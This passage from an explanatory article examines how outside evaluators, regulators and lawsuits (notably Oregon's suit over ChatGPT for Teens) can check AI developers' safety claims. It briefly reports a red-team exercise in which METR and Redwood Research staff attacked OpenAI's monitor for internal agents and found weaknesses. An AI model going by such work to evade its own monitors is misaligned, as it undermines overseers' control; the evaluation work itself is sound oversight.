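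Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

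SecureBio's review could test Anthropic's judgement about biological weapons, but reviewing a document can't replace the missing trial with trained biologists. METR is in a stronger position, since by November 5 it had published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on automated research and on models misbehaving in high-stakes settings.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of Anthropic's model architecture. Anthropic has good privacy reasons to withhold customer data, but without it evaluators can't directly check how often real users are in distress or how well the chatbot answers them. If OpenAI gave evaluators access on the same terms, they could examine how it calculated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and test the classifier on invented conversations, but they couldn't confirm the figure from the underlying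 chats. OpenAI could let them inspect a random sample of chats with identifying details removed, though intimate conversations are hard to make fully anonymous.

Financial ties can also make an evaluator's findings harder to trust. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A critic who distrusts Anthropic's own assessments has little reason to trust those of its business partner, even though Accenture's work may be excellent.

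OpenAI has been slower to announce its arrangements. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to reprint a CNBC report. OpenAI dismissed three employees that month, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees will tell an embedded evaluator less if they fear for their jobs.

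OpenAI has nevertheless allowed some close inspection. On October 22, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. The exercise did not cover how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

None of these arrangements is compulsory. Tom's Guide describes the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September as a commitment to use independent external auditors. The CNBC report quotes softer wording, which encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary under either reading, and a company could dismiss evaluators it finds too critical.

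### Governments that can demand answers

A regulator with legal powers can demand information without a developer's consent. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four makers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Such notices can reveal facts that a company would prefer not to publish, such as how it checks ages or responds to talk of suicide. But the regulator still has to rely on the company's answers unless it can test them. If a regulator had required OpenAI to say exactly how long parental alerts take to become active, the answer would have cleared up part of the company's dispute with Common Sense Media.

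The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. In principle, it could rerun OpenAI's tests on the models behind ChatGPT. It is less clear how much access developers must give outside evaluators before regulators step in. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term.

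Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors check, because existing AI laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its content. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed a weak policy. In California, SB 813 proposed state-approved independent organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register would make it easier to identify unqualified or conflicted auditors, but it wouldn't give qualified auditors any more access.

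Investigators can also demand evidence after something goes wrong. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unlike METR, the attorney general doesn't have to accept OpenAI's choice of dates and questions, although OpenAI could ask a court to narrow the subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has also opened an industry-wide investigation. Much of what the two investigations find may never become public.

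### Oregon's lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it wasn't. Eight other states had sued the company in October, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion in damages and a court order to stop OpenAI from "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of ChatGPT and ChatGPT for Teens, as quoted in Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.

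Oregon accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, failing to disclose serious safety problems and marketing ChatGPT unfairly to children and teenagers, according to the state Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it would keep working with experts on safeguards such as parental controls, and that it favoured policies that apply to the whole industry "and not just one company".

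The case turns partly on the earlier dispute over alerts. State officials wrote that ChatGPT for Teens didn't alert parents when children raised subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the complaint also cites Common Sense Media's finding that the product offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases that called for one. (Freedom Bunker reposts other outlets' stories, so the complaint itself would be a better source for this.)

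If the case survives OpenAI's early attempts to have it dismissed, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Oregon could ask for OpenAI's alert logs, its internal tests of ChatGPT for Teens and any staff messages about the three-hour delay. OpenAI could seek Common Sense Media's unpublished records of when it linked each test account. The lawsuit might therefore fill in missing evidence on both sides.

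But that could take years, and the judge could keep sensitive records sealed. The companies may also settle first. When Oregon announced the lawsuit, it also announced a $125 million settlement in which Meta agreed to limit how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day. A similar deal with OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without revealing why the alerts failed.

Parents want to know how often ChatGPT fails teenagers in distress, but even a full trial might not answer that. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke Oregon's law, which depends largely on what the company knew and what it told the public. It could find that OpenAI misled parents without calculating a failure rate or deciding whether Common Sense Media's 95% threshold was reasonable.
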